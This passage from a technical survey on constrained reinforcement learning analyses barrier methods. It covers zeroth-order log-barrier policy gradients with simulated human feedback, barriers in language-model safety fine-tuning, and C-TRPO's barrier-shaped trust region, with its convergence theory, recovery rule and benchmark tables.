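ZO-LBPG stops when the norm of the estimated barrier gradient is at most η/2, and the proofs require the error in that estimate to be at most η/4. The formula multiplies an error in the gradient gᵢ by η/hᵢ, which is bounded if the margin hᵢ stays above a fixed multiple of η. As in LB-SGD, it multiplies an error in hᵢ by roughly η‖∇hᵢ‖/hᵢ², which grows as 1/η when hᵢ is of order η. Gradients therefore need an accuracy of order η, and margins an accuracy of order η².

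At the toy problem's barrier optimum, h = η. With η = 0.05, the permitted error is about 0.006 in each gradient, or about 0.0006 in the margin if the gradients are exact. Reducing η to 0.005 divides the permitted gradient error by 10 and the permitted margin error by 100.

The guarantee assumes a known, strictly feasible starting policy and the same constraint qualification as Ni and Kamgarpour's. With high probability, every policy in the main sequence then keeps all margins above cη, and every perturbed policy keeps them above cη/2. The second bound holds because μ is small enough that a perturbation can reduce the margins by at most half of the guaranteed cη. The constant c again falls exponentially with the number of constraints, from at most 0.083 with one to at most 0.00001 with three.

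Under the Fisher and transfer-error assumptions, the final policy is also within about ε of the best feasible one, apart from logarithms, problem constants and the transfer error. This takes about ε⁻² updates, with the following costs:

| | Margins | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories per update | ε⁻⁴ | d³ε⁻³ |
| Evaluators per question | ε⁻² | d²ε⁻² |
| Total trajectories | ε⁻⁶ | d³ε⁻⁵ |
| Total human answers | ε⁻⁸ | d⁵ε⁻⁷ |

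Estimating the margins requires no perturbations, so the number of trajectories and human answers it takes does not depend on d. Chen and colleagues point out that the leading terms, ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁸, are therefore independent of the number of parameters, and that ε⁻⁶ matches LB-SGD's rate. But these terms dominate only when ε is extremely small. Leaving constants aside, even with d = 8 the gradients require more trajectories than the margins until ε falls below 1/512, and more human answers until it falls below 1/32,768. For a network with millions of trainable parameters, d³ exceeds 10¹⁸, so the gradients require more trajectories unless ε is below 10⁻¹⁸.

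### The synthetic test

The first experiment used a random CMDP with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 harmlessness constraints. The policy had 18 parameters and started with margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. Simulated evaluators answered according to the Bradley–Terry model. The comparison method was ZPGPD-HF, the zeroth-order primal-dual algorithm of Liu, Kline and Wei. Chen and colleagues extended it to several constraints and used a separate random direction for each pair. They ran both methods for 2,000 iterations with ten seeds, under low noise (64 evaluators per question) and high noise (8 evaluators per question and smaller batches).

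| | ZO-LBPG, low noise | ZO-LBPG, high noise | ZPGPD-HF, low noise | ZPGPD-HF, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible iterations | 0% | 0% | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| Smallest margin, main policies | 0.081 | 0.127 | −0.118 | −0.179 |
| Smallest margin, perturbed policies | 0.052 | 0.048 | −0.192 | −0.242 |
| Final reward gap | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG gave up much of the possible reward gain to stay safe. The starting policy's reward was 1.44 below the best feasible reward. ZO-LBPG closed 60% of that gap at low noise and 35% at high noise, while ZPGPD-HF closed about 94% and 88%.

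As its theory predicts, ZPGPD-HF's average margin over the second half of training was close to zero, while individual policies repeatedly crossed the boundary. Chen and colleagues tuned its step sizes, but every setting they tried left between 33% and 83% of the policies infeasible. Sharing seeds within pairs reduced the infeasible share only from 66.6% to 64.1%, so gradient noise was not the main cause. A natural remedy would be to tighten its thresholds by slightly more than its worst violation, much as Ni and Kamgarpour did by a fixed amount for RPG-PD. None of the reported runs tightened the thresholds this way, so it is unclear how much reward ZO-LBPG gives up compared with a more cautious primal-dual method.

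Better estimates improved ZO-LBPG's reward without affecting its safety. Doubling the number of pairs at low noise reduced the reward gap from 0.58 to 0.48, and using independent seeds within pairs increased it to 0.65.

The theorem does not cover these runs, which test a more practical version of the algorithm. Ni and Kamgarpour's formula for softmax policies would give a curvature limit M of about 89, but Chen and colleagues used 0.5, five times the largest curvature they measured. They also based the confidence widths on the spread of the data, because the theoretical widths would have required far larger samples. With three constraints and the η of 0.05 they used, the theorem guarantees a margin of at most about 0.0000005, so the observed margins were far larger than the guaranteed margin.

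### The language-model test

The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on prompts from a public safety dataset. Chen and colleagues froze the model and trained only 8 added parameters, because the noise of zeroth-order estimates grows with the number of trained parameters. Before training, they used pairs of responses from the dataset to find directions in the model's internal activations that separate unsafe from safe responses, and more helpful from less helpful ones. The 8 parameters control shifts along those directions at four places in the network. Much of the result depended on finding suitable directions first. When the directions were derived from the model's weights alone, changing the parameters altered almost every response but barely changed average helpfulness or harmlessness.

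The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF supplied the hidden scores, rescaled from 0 to 5, and 256 simulated evaluators answered each question. The harmlessness threshold was 2.25, which gave the starting policy a margin of 0.89. Its helpfulness started at 2.39. The table shows the results after 300 iterations, with final figures averaged over the last 100. The two constrained methods used three seeds, and training on helpfulness alone used one.

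| | Infeasible iterations | Smallest estimated margin | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness only | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

Part of ZPGPD-HF's advantage came from infeasible policies. Its feasible policies averaged 2.86, so a developer who needs only a safe final model could do better than ZO-LBPG by keeping one of them. ZO-LBPG's margin settled near 0.17, about one confidence width from the boundary, and more precise margin estimates would have let it move closer.

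The smallest estimated margin, 0.025, could have arisen by chance. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the lowest of several hundred estimates scattered around a true margin of 0.17 would be about that small. ZO-LBPG's main policies may well have been feasible throughout. The evidence for the perturbed policies is weaker because each produced only one response, so the test could check their average margin in each iteration but not whether any particular one was infeasible.

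The simulated evaluators limit what the experiment can show about learning without a reward model. They are the Safe RLHF reward and cost models with random noise added, and the same models score the final policies. If those models score a harmful response as safe, the error affects both training and evaluation. The simulated answers also follow exactly the curve that the algorithm assumes, and real people's answers may not.

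Real evaluators could not have supplied enough answers for this experiment. Each iteration used 524,288 answers, and each run used 157 million. If the 70 annotators from Safe RLHF had done the work, each would have had to answer more than two million questions for a single run, which trained 8 parameters.

A feasible starting model is also harder to arrange in practice than in an experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a fine-tuned model, citing Safe RLHF. But Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned model whose responses were split almost evenly around a cost of zero, so that model probably had little margin under a strict limit. ZO-LBPG has no recovery step for a model that starts over the limit.

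### Other barriers in language-model fine-tuning

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the smoothed log barrier of Kervadec and colleagues, which works even from an infeasible start. The method minimises the ordinary fine-tuning loss while requiring minimum average scores for chosen properties, such as harmlessness or brevity. Training roughly follows the central path by lowering η gradually and taking one gradient step at each value.

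Outside the limits, the multiplier is 1/η, so it rises from 1 to 100 as η falls from 1 to 0.01. The penalty for violations therefore starts small and grows, which suits safe convergence but allows infeasible policies early on. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that convergence isn't guaranteed for a language model. In their experiments, both the barrier and a Lagrange-multiplier method met the constraints, but the barrier achieved a lower task loss. They found the Lagrange-multiplier method extremely sensitive to its learning rate.

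*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that multipliers did better than the same smoothed barrier. Its method maximises people's preference for a model's responses on one quality while keeping their preference on other qualities above set minimums. One likely reason for the result is that the method uses a fixed dataset and a concave problem, in which a formula gives the best policy for any set of multipliers. Safe RLHF, by contrast, has to adjust the policy by gradient steps as the multipliers change. Like ZO-LBPG, the method constrains a lower bound on each estimate to guard against estimation error.

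Other fine-tuning methods use penalties that cannot guarantee a policy stays within a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces Safe RLHF's changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?* (2025), which trains a text watermark into a model's weights, limits a loss with what it calls exponential and quadratic barrier functions. Both are finite everywhere, and the quadratic one is zero until the loss exceeds its limit. The paper does not describe either as a full interior-point method, because the design deliberately allows some violation.

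## C-TRPO: a trust region that cannot cross the budget

Constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), which Milosevic and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, avoids barrier bias by putting the barrier into the distance that limits each update. Near the budget, this distance becomes larger for policy changes that alter the cost, but not for those that leave it the same. The barrier doesn't shift the optimum, because the distance affects only the path the policy takes to reach it.

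### Building the distance

TRPO's average KL divergence is the Bregman divergence of the negative conditional entropy Φ(d), a function of the occupancy measure d. C-TRPO adds a function of the margin to it:

Φ_C(d) = Φ(d) + β φ(h(d)), where h(d) = b − Σ d(s, a) c(s, a)

Here φ is a convex function on the positive numbers whose slope falls to minus infinity as its argument approaches zero, and β > 0 is the barrier strength. With several budgets, each adds its own term.

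The Bregman divergence of a sum is the sum of the Bregman divergences, so the two parts can be worked out separately. The first gives the average KL divergence as before. For the second, the margin is linear in d, so the gradient of φ(h(d)) is −φ′(h) times the table of costs. Substituting this into the definition leaves an ordinary Bregman divergence between two numbers, the margins h₁ and h₂:

D_φ(h₁‖h₂) = φ(h₁) − φ(h₂) − φ′(h₂)(h₁ − h₂)

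The full divergence D_C is the average KL divergence plus β times D_φ. The ideal update from a policy π to a new policy π′ is then TRPO's with a different distance:

maximise 𝔸_r(π′) subject to D_C(π‖π′) ≤ δ

Let h be the current margin and h′ the new one. D_φ(h‖h′) is the gap at h between φ and its tangent drawn at h′. As h′ approaches zero, that tangent slopes down ever more steeply, so by the time it reaches h it lies far below φ. To see that the gap has no limit, pick any margin m between h′ and h. The tangent is at or below φ(m) at m, because φ is convex, and from there to h it falls by another |φ′(h′)|(h − m). The gap is therefore at least

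φ(h) − φ(m) + |φ′(h′)|(h − m)

and the last term grows without bound. A trust region of finite radius cannot contain a policy on the budget boundary, just as a KL trust region cannot contain a policy that drops an action entirely.

If the starting policy is strictly feasible, the ideal update would thus produce only strictly feasible policies, whatever the radius δ. But this update requires the true cost of every candidate policy, so in practice C-TRPO uses a surrogate divergence, which replaces the true change in cost with the surrogate advantage.

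The construction depends on working with occupancy measures. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, point out that TRPO's distance is not a Bregman divergence when written as a function of the action probabilities. Bregman divergences are convex in their first argument, and Müller and Cayci give an example with two states and two actions where TRPO's distance is not.

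### Two choices of barrier

Milosevic and colleagues suggest −log x and x log x for φ, but they state the condition on φ with the wrong sign, as φ′(x) → +∞ when x falls to zero. No convex function satisfies this, because the slope of a convex function cannot rise as x falls. Both of their examples have φ′(x) → −∞ instead. Their proofs rely on the general theory in *Hessian Riemannian gradient flows in convex programming* (Alvarez, Bolte and Brahic, 2004), which also requires φ′(x) → −∞.

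The two choices give

−log x: D_φ(h‖h′) = h/h′ − 1 − log(h/h′)
x log x: D_φ(h‖h′) = h log(h/h′) − h + h′

In the toy problem, a plain KL trust region of radius 0.01 extends up to p = 0.260 when centred at p = 0.20, and past the budget when centred at p = 0.29. The table shows how far the region extends with a barrier of strength β = 1.

| | −log x | x log x |
|---|---|---|
| Value of φ at zero | infinite | 0 |
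| Slope φ′(x) | −1/x | log x + 1 |
| Curvature φ″(x) | 1/x² | 1/x |
| Highest p reached from 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.233 |
| Highest p reached from 0.29 | 0.291 | 0.298 |

With −log x, the divergence depends only on the ratio of the two margins, so at these settings an update can never use up more than about 13% of the margin, however small the margin is. With x log x, the protection weakens near the boundary. From a margin of 0.001, the trust region extends down to about 0.00000002, which is technically feasible but leaves almost no room for error in the estimated cost.

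The ratio also makes the −log x divergence independent of the units of cost. If cost and budget are measured in units a hundred times larger, every margin becomes a hundred times smaller. The −log x divergence doesn't change, but the x log x divergence shrinks by a factor of a hundred, so β has to rise to compensate.

The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. The ideal update puts the new policy second, and both barriers are then infinite at the boundary. The surrogate puts the new policy first. In that order, −log x still gives an infinite value at the boundary, but x log x gives only h, the current margin, so the boundary lies inside the surrogate trust region once h is below roughly δ/β. Milosevic and colleagues set the divergence to infinity for any policy with a negative predicted margin, so the region still ends at the budget. However, it ends abruptly, as in CPO,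 without the divergence first rising steeply. They still chose x log x for their experiments because it performed better.

### How the barrier reshapes a step

Like TRPO, C-TRPO approximates the objective by a linear function and the divergence by a quadratic. The quadratic does not depend on the order of the divergence's arguments. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, show that where the two arguments coincide, a Bregman divergence has the same second derivatives in either one, equal to those of the mirror function.

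For C-TRPO's mirror function they come in two parts. Müller and Montúfar prove that the conditional entropy, carried over from occupancy measures to the parameters θ, gives the Fisher information matrix G. The barrier's second derivative with respect to d is βφ″(h) times the outer product of the cost table with itself. By the chain rule, the cost table becomes g_c, the gradient of V_c with respect to θ. The matrix that replaces G is therefore

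H = G + w g_c g_cᵀ, with w = βφ″(h)

A parameter change x now has squared length

xᵀHx = xᵀGx + w (g_c · x)²

The extra term depends only on g_c · x, the predicted change in cost. If a step x does not change the cost, its length is the same as under TRPO, even right next to the budget. Suppose the toy problem had a third action with reward 0.5 and cost 0. Moving probability from the safe action to this one would raise the reward without changing the cost, so the barrier would not shorten that step. The length assigned to a step that changes the cost grows as the margin shrinks, so the trust region allows only a smaller step in that direction.

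Using H in place of G in the natural policy gradient gives the constrained natural policy gradient (C-NPG), which moves θ along H⁻¹g_r. Since H differs from G by a single outer product, its inverse has a simple form:

H⁻¹g_r = G⁻¹(g_r − λg_c), with λ = wr / (1 + ws)

where r = g_rᵀG⁻¹g_c and s = g_cᵀG⁻¹g_c, as in CPO's update. The direction has the same form as CPO's, with a different rule for λ. Far from the budget, w is small and λ is close to zero. As the margin vanishes, w grows without limit and λ approaches r/s, which is the multiplier CPO uses when a policy is exactly on the boundary. At that point the step runs parallel to the boundary.

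The barrier also slows the rise in cost by a factor of 1 + ws. In the toy problem with β = 1 and −log x, this factor is 3 at p = 0.1, 17 at p = 0.2 and about 2,060 at p = 0.29. With x log x, the factors at the same points are 1.5, 2.6 and 22. A policy whose reward gradient points away from the budget is slowed by the same factor, because a quadratic has the same value for a rise in cost as for an equal fall.

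The barrier lowers the most that one update can change the predicted cost from √(2δs) to

√(2δs / (1 + ws))

Close to the boundary, the quadratic model allows the cost to rise by about h√(2δ/β) for −log x, which is 14% of the margin h when δ = 0.01 and β = 1. For x log x the allowed rise is about √(2δh/β), which exceeds the whole margin once h falls below 2δ/β = 0.02. At p = 0.29, the model allows a rise of 0.0138 when the margin is 0.01. The line search has to reject such steps by checking the divergence itself.

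### Why the flow never leaves the feasible set

The convergence theory covers C-NPG in continuous time, as a flow in which θ moves with velocity H⁻¹g_r. (If H is singular, a pseudo-inverse replaces H⁻¹.) Milosevic and colleagues prove two theorems about this flow. The first is that the feasible set is invariant, so a flow that starts strictly feasible stays feasible.

The proof moves from parameters to occupancy measures. If the parametrisation is rich enough, the occupancy measure d_t follows a gradient flow of its own, in which the second-derivative matrix of Φ_C times the velocity of d_t equals R, the table of rewards. The left side is also the rate of change of ∇Φ_C(d_t). Integrating from time 0 to t gives

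∇Φ_C(d_t) = ∇Φ_C(d₀) + tR

up to components that point out of the polytope of occupancy measures. After any finite time, the right side is finite. At the boundary ∇Φ_C would be infinite, so the flow cannot have reached it.

Alvarez and colleagues prove this for a broad class of mirror functions, those of Legendre type. Their definition requires the gradient to blow up on the whole boundary of the function's domain. The conditional entropy does not meet this requirement, because its gradient blows up only on the part of the boundary that occupancy measures can reach. Müller and Montúfar relaxed the definition to include it.

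For the toy problem with −log x, the equation is

log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) + β/h_t = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + β/h₀ + t

If p_t reached 0.3, the term β/h_t would be infinite and nothing else in the equation could balance it.

Milosevic and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a problem with two states and two actions. They ran C-NPG from ten feasible starting policies with β = 0.01 and β = 1. No trajectory crossed the budget with either value, and the larger β gave more cautious trajectories.

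### Convergence without barrier bias

According to the second theorem, V_r(π_t) converges to the highest reward of any feasible policy. The barrier strength β affects the path and speed of convergence but not the limit.

If several feasible policies are optimal, the flow converges to the one with the smallest divergence D_C from the starting policy. This tends to leave a margin below the budget when some optimal policy has one. Suppose the toy problem had another action with reward 1 and cost 0. Every mixture of this action and the risky one with p ≤ 0.3 would then be optimal, and the flow would end at a mixture strictly inside the budget. Milosevic and colleagues state more generally that the limit meets as few budgets with equality as an optimal policy can.

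With −log x, "the smallest divergence" has no meaning if every optimal policy lies on the budget boundary, because all of them are then infinitely far from the start. Alvarez and colleagues resolve this for linear programmes with separable barriers by excluding from the comparison any constraint that every optimal point meets with equality.

Both theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The CMDP has finitely many states and actions, and every policy visits every state. The second condition holds if every state has some chance of being the starting state.
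- The parametrisation is regular, so that some change in θ can produce any small change in the action probabilities. A softmax policy with a separate parameter for each state-action pair qualifies.
- The gradients, the margin and the matrix H are exact.
- The starting policy is strictly feasible, since φ is undefined otherwise.

Regularity is the most restrictive of these for neural networks. It requires at least as many parameters as there are free action probabilities, which is |S|(|A| − 1) for |S| states and |A| actions. No network has enough parameters for a robot with continuous joint angles. The one-weight network discussed under IPO also violates regularity, and a flow that starts below its local maximum stops at that maximum.

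With −log x, however, staying feasible requires much less than the theorem assumes. The margin changes at the rate −r/(1 + ws). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r is at most √(qs) in absolute value, where q = g_rᵀG⁻¹g_r, and √s/(1 + ws) is never more than 1/(2√w). The margin therefore falls no faster than

h √q / (2√β)

q is bounded whenever the rewards are, so the margin shrinks at most exponentially and cannot reach zero in finite time. This argument works for any differentiable policy, including the one-weight network, for as long as the flow exists. For x log x, the same steps give a bound of ½√(qh/β), which is too weak to rule out reaching the boundary in finite time. Ruling that out would also require assuming that the cost gradient does not vanish near the boundary.

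Regularity adds convergence to the best feasible policy, because it turns a non-convex problem in θ into a linear one in d. *A Lifted Hessian-Riemannian Gradient Flow for LQR Synthesis under Passivity Constraints* (2026), which applies flows of this kind to controller design, also separates feasibility from convergence. The flow can stay inside the region for a non-convex objective, but the proof that it reaches the best value requires a convex objective.

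### The flow as a central path

The flow also has a close connection to the log-barrier methods. The integrated equation for ∇Φ_C is exactly the condition for d_t to solve a regularised problem, so at each time t the policy π_t maximises

V_r(π) − (1/t) · D_C(π‖π₀)

over the feasible policies. Alvarez and colleagues prove this for linear objectives in general, and Müller, Çayci and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, give a short proof for the case where the mirror function is the entropy. (The formula in the paper on central path proximal policy optimisation has a plus sign before the divergence, which would reward the policy for moving far from its start.)

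With −log x, writing out the barrier part of the divergence gives

V_r(π) + (β/t) · [ log(h/h₀) − h/h₀ + 1 ] − (1/t) · average KL(π, π₀)

The first part of the bracket is the log barrier from IPO and LB-SGD, with weight η = β/t. The other terms keep the policy near its starting point and weaken as t grows. C-NPG therefore follows nearly the same central path as an interior-point solver, but it needs no schedule for η, because η falls as the policy follows the reward gradient. This is why Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as a barrier method whose barrier recedes as the policy approaches.

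The toy problem shows the correspondence in detail. The margin obeys

h′ = −1 / ( 1/(p(1 − p)) + βφ″(h) )

where h′ now stands for the rate of change of h. Near the boundary the second term in the denominator dominates. With −log x this leaves h′ ≈ −h²/β, whose solution is

h = 1 / (1/h₀ + t/β) ≈ β/t

With a log barrier of weight η, the optimum has a margin of η, so the flow at time t is close to the barrier optimum for η = β/t. When the flow starts from p = 0.1 with β = 1, its exact margin at t = 10 is 0.071, compared with a β/t of 0.1. At t = 100 the margin is 0.0096, compared with 0.01, and at t = 1,000 the two agree to within half a per cent.

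With x log x, the equation near the boundary is h′ ≈ −h/β, so the margin h decays exponentially, as e^(−t/β). From the same start, with β = 1, the margin is 0.000035 at t = 10. The policy still follows a path of regularised optima, but this is not the classical log-barrier path, because x log x is finite at zero. The policy gets close to the budget much sooner than it would on the log-barrier path.

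Both barriers belong to a family studied by Müller and Montúfar, with curvature φ″(x) = x^(−σ). The entropy has σ = 1 and the log barrier has σ = 2. Müller and Montúfar applied these functions to the entries of the occupancy measure rather than to a cost margin, but the pattern is the same. For σ between 1 and 2, they prove that the lost reward shrinks as t^(−1/(σ−1)), and their experiments suggest that this rate also holds from σ = 2 upwards. At σ = 2 the rate is 1/t, as in the toy problem. The squared distance has σ = 0 and its slope stays finite at zero, so a flow based on it can reach the boundary in finite time.

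The regularised problem also gives a simple bound on the lost reward. Since π_t scores at least as well as any other feasible policy π,

V_r(π) − V_r(π_t) ≤ D_C(π‖π₀) / t

With x log x, the best feasible policy is a finite distance from the start. In the toy example the bound is 0.354/t, far above the true loss. With −log x, the distance to a policy on the boundary is infinite, so the comparison must use a policy slightly inside it. Letting that policy approach the boundary as t grows gives a bound of order log(t)/t, the rate that Müller and Montúfar prove for log barriers on the occupancy measure. Müller and Cayci show that the ordinary natural-gradient flow converges exponentially without a budget, so the −log x barrier causes the slow final approach in the toy problem.

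### From the flow to finite updates

A real algorithm takes steps of finite size, which the flow theorems do not cover. If C-NPG used a fixed step size α on the toy problem, a step near the boundary would use up about αh²/β of the margin h with −log x, which is less than h once h is below β/α. With x log x, it would use up about αh/β, so any α larger than β would eventually carry the policy over the budget.

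C-TRPO instead scales each step to fill the trust region, which changes how flow time relates to the number of updates. With −log x, each update uses about the same fraction of the margin, so the margin shrinks geometrically from one update to the next, even though it falls only as β/t in flow time. With x log x, the distance to the boundary is finite in the geometry that H defines. From a margin of 0.1, with δ = 0.01 and β = 1, the toy policy is about five full steps from the boundary. The flow never gets there in finite time because it slows down, whereas C-TRPO's steps keep a constant length in this geometry.

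As the barrier strength β falls to zero, C-TRPO's trust region around a strictly feasible policy grows to fill the interior of CPO's region. From p = 0.29 with −log x, the exact region extends to 0.2913 when β = 1, to 0.2968 when β = 0.01 and to 0.2999 when β = 0.0001, while CPO's region ends at 0.3. Milosevic and colleagues conclude that the C-TRPO update approaches the CPO update. They add that repeating one update with ever smaller β would amount to solving CPO's problem by an interior-point method.

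This limit applies to the trust region but not to its quadratic model. For a fixed margin, w = βφ″(h) goes to zero with β, so H reduces to G and the model no longer depends on the budget. The proposed step becomes TRPO's, and only the line search keeps it within budget. The line search can only shorten the step, whereas CPO can move along the budget boundary to find more reward. C-TRPO with a very small β therefore approximates CPO poorly in practice.

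At the other extreme, a very large β confines each update to policies with almost the same predicted cost as the current one. This is safe, but progress is slow if the optimum has a higher cost.

C-TRPO keeps TRPO's guarantee on reward. The barrier term is never negative, so every policy in C-TRPO's region is also within TRPO's KL radius, and one update can lower the true reward by at most √(2δ) · γε_r/(1 − γ). For the cost, Milosevic and colleagues prove a slightly stronger bound than CPO's:

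V_c(π′) ≤ V_c(π) + 𝔸_c(π′) + √(2δ_β) · γε_c / (1 − γ), with δ_β = δ − βD_φ

Here, D_φ is the surrogate version of the barrier term. The barrier term and the KL divergence share the radius δ, so the more the barrier uses, the less is left for the KL divergence, and a smaller KL divergence means a smaller error in the predicted cost. At p = 0.2 with −log x and β = 1, the barrier uses about 95% of the radius for a step to the edge of the region. The allowance for error is then less than a quarter of CPO's for the same ε_c. Far inside the budget, the barrier uses almost none of the radius, so the two allowances are nearly equal.

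C-TRPO keeps the predicted cost V_c(π) + 𝔸_c(π′) below the budget. But the bound still allows the true cost to exceed the budget, because the barrier acts only on the predicted cost.

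## C-TRPO in practice: estimation, recovery and benchmark results

In practice, Milosevic and colleagues replace the true change in cost, which C-TRPO cannot know in advance, with the surrogate cost advantage, written A below. If h is the current margin, a candidate policy has a predicted margin of h − A, and the barrier part of the divergence becomes

D̄_φ = φ(h − A) − φ(h) + φ′(h) A

Putting the new policy first makes this term a convex function of A and places the tangent at a margin that the algorithm can estimate. (Part of the paper's appendix gives the last term a minus sign, which would allow negative values.)

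### A barrier of finite height

For x log x, the barrier used in the experiments, the formula simplifies to

D̄_φ = A − (h − A) log( h / (h − A) )

This form shows why the barrier is finite at the boundary. As A approaches h, the logarithm grows without limit, but h − A shrinks faster, so their product goes to zero and only h remains.

The surrogate's slope, log(h/(h − A)), is still infinite at the boundary. This would stop the policy if the surrogate were in the objective, because an optimiser follows slopes. A trust region instead compares the value of the divergence with δ, so the barrier is too low to stop an update once βh is below δ.

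With −log x, the surrogate is log(h/(h − A)) − A/h, which goes to infinity as A approaches h. The table shows how much of the margin one update may use when δ = 0.01 and β = 1, counting only the barrier term.

| Current margin h | x log x | −log x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 13% |
| 0.02 | 81% | 13% |
| 0.01 or less | 100% | 13% |

In the toy problem at p = 0.295, the margin is 0.005. Moving to p = 0.3, exactly on the budget, adds 0.005 of barrier divergence and about 0.00006 of KL divergence. Together these are roughly half the permitted total, so only the rule that excludes negative predicted margins stops the policy at the budget.

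The margin at which the barrier becomes too low depends on the units of cost. Suppose the budget is 25 per 1,000-step episode. If the margin is measured in cost per episode, the barrier is too low only when the margin is below 0.01, or 0.04% of the budget. If costs are averaged per step, as in the theory, the budget is 0.025 and the same threshold of 0.01 is 40% of it, so the barrier is too low for any policy that costs more than 15 per episode.

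The proof that C-TRPO approaches CPO as β falls to zero assumes that the surrogate is infinite at the boundary, but with x log x it is finite there. The conclusion still holds because it depends only on the barrier being finite inside the budget.

### Other ways over the budget

If the estimated margin is wrong, even an infinite barrier will be in the wrong place. C-TRPO estimates both h and A from samples and uses the estimates as they are, whereas LB-SGD uses a lower confidence bound on the margin.

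Suppose the toy policy is at p = 0.28, with a true margin of 0.02. With 1,000 sampled actions, an underestimate of one standard error makes the margin look like 0.034. The x log x trust region then extends to about p = 0.301, which exceeds the budget. With −log x, it ends near p = 0.285 because the step is limited to 13% of the estimated margin. A barrier that limits each update to a fixed fraction of the margin therefore also gives some protection against noise.

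The quadratic approximation adds another error. Near the boundary, the proposed step can overshoot the budget, and the line search that should shorten it relies on the same estimates of h and A.

Milosevic and colleagues note that the policies never leave the feasible set if δ is small and the advantage estimates are accurate enough. They do not say how small or how accurate, and leave finite-sample behaviour to later work.

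### The algorithm and its recovery rule

C-TRPO takes a starting policy, a barrier strength β and a recovery level b_H, which is at most b. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost and both advantages.
2. Choose a mode. If the previous policy was in reward mode, stay there as long as the cost is at most b. If it was in recovery, return to reward mode only when the cost is at most b_H.
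3. In reward mode, set the objective to the reward surrogate and the distance to the KL divergence plus the barrier term. In recovery, set the objective to the negative of the cost surrogate and the distance to the plain KL divergence.
4. Compute a TRPO step for that objective and distance, with the usual conjugate-gradient calculation and line search.

The recovery step omits the barrier because φ is undefined for a negative margin. It is the same as CPO's recovery step, but recovery continues until the cost falls to a threshold b_H, set below the budget b. The experiments used b_H = 0.8b, so with a budget of 25, recovery ended at a cost of 20.

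The costs in this example are invented, but the decisions follow the rule.

| Policy | Cost | Next update | Added to cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | recovery | 35 |
| 1 | 48 | recovery | 23 |
| 2 | 37 | recovery | 12 |
| 3 | 28 | recovery | 3 |
| 4 | 22 | recovery | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | reward | 0 |
| 6 | 21 | reward | 0 |
| 7 | 24 | reward | 0 |
| 8 | 26 | recovery | 1 |
| 9 | 19 | reward | 0 |

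Policy 4 has a lower cost than policy 7, yet C-TRPO keeps reducing the cost of policy 4 while it updates policy 7 to increase reward. This is hysteresis, because the update depends on the recent past. Policy 8 exceeds the budget by only 1, perhaps because of an estimation error, which is enough to restart recovery.

Without the stricter level, C-TRPO can get stuck at the boundary when it starts over budget. The barrier's stiffness near the boundary may explain this. If recovery ended at a cost of 24.9, the margin would be 0.1, compared with 5 at a cost of 20. At margin h, the curvature of x log x is 1/h, so the barrier would be 50 times as stiff. It resists falls in cost as much as rises, so the policy could move little except along the boundary. A small error in the next cost estimate would then send it back into recovery, which ignores reward.

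Hysteresis gives the policy room to earn reward before it nears the budget again, provided the gap between b_H and b is larger than the typical error in the cost estimate. The theory does not bound recovery time, and the policy could stop at a local minimum of the cost that is still over budget.

### Cost regret as a measure

Milosevic and colleagues judge safety during training by cost regret, which is 74 in the example above. Final cost alone would not show most of that excess. Cost regret grows with the number of updates, so it is only comparable between runs of the same length. It also counts one policy that exceeds the budget by 100 the same as 100 policies that each exceed it by 1.

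Noise also adds to cost regret. A policy whose true cost is exactly 25 has no true regret, but about half of its measured costs will be above 25, and the measurements below 25 do not offset them. Methods that settle well inside the budget avoid this. Cost regret also follows the CMDP in summing costs over time. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) consider such sums natural for fuel or total exposure, but less natural for limits that apply at every step, such as those on joint torque.

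### The benchmark

The main experiment compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. The four locomotion tasks reward distance and penalise high speed, while the four navigation tasks reward reaching goals and penalise unsafe states. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds, and C-TRPO used β = 1 throughout.

The table compares C-TRPO with CPO and with two methods known for low regret, PCPO and P3O. PCPO takes a TRPO step and then projects the policy back towards the budget. P3O adds a penalty to PPO's objective when the policy exceeds the budget. Each cell gives final return, final cost and cost regret.

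| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3099; 18.8; 244 | 3107; 25.1; 1,324 | 1710; 17.7; 251 | 3123; 21.2; 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 2834; 20.0; 105 | 2824; 23.1; 1,142 | 1228; 17.0; 81 | 3020; 27.0; 228 |
| Humanoid | 5513; 12.2; 186 | 5570; 16.2; 117 | 4632; 9.4; 56 | 5492; 4.2; 0 |
| Hopper | 1669; 20.4; 1,056 | 1696; 25.7; 3,568 | 1285; 27.8; 1,423 | 1634; 14.6; 14 |
| Racecar Circle | 30.3; 21.7; 1,466 | 29.8; 23.1; 2,247 | 6.9; 15.8; 4,060 | 0.9; 13.1; 1,368 |
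| Point Goal | 20.9; 29.6; 2,460 | 20.4; 28.2; 2,532 | 18.8; 28.9; 2,674 | 5.7; 17.1; 1,215 |
| Point Push | 0.9; 27.1; 2,626 | 0.7; 28.9; 2,701 | 1.3; 20.3; 1,825 | 0.7; 14.1; 832 |
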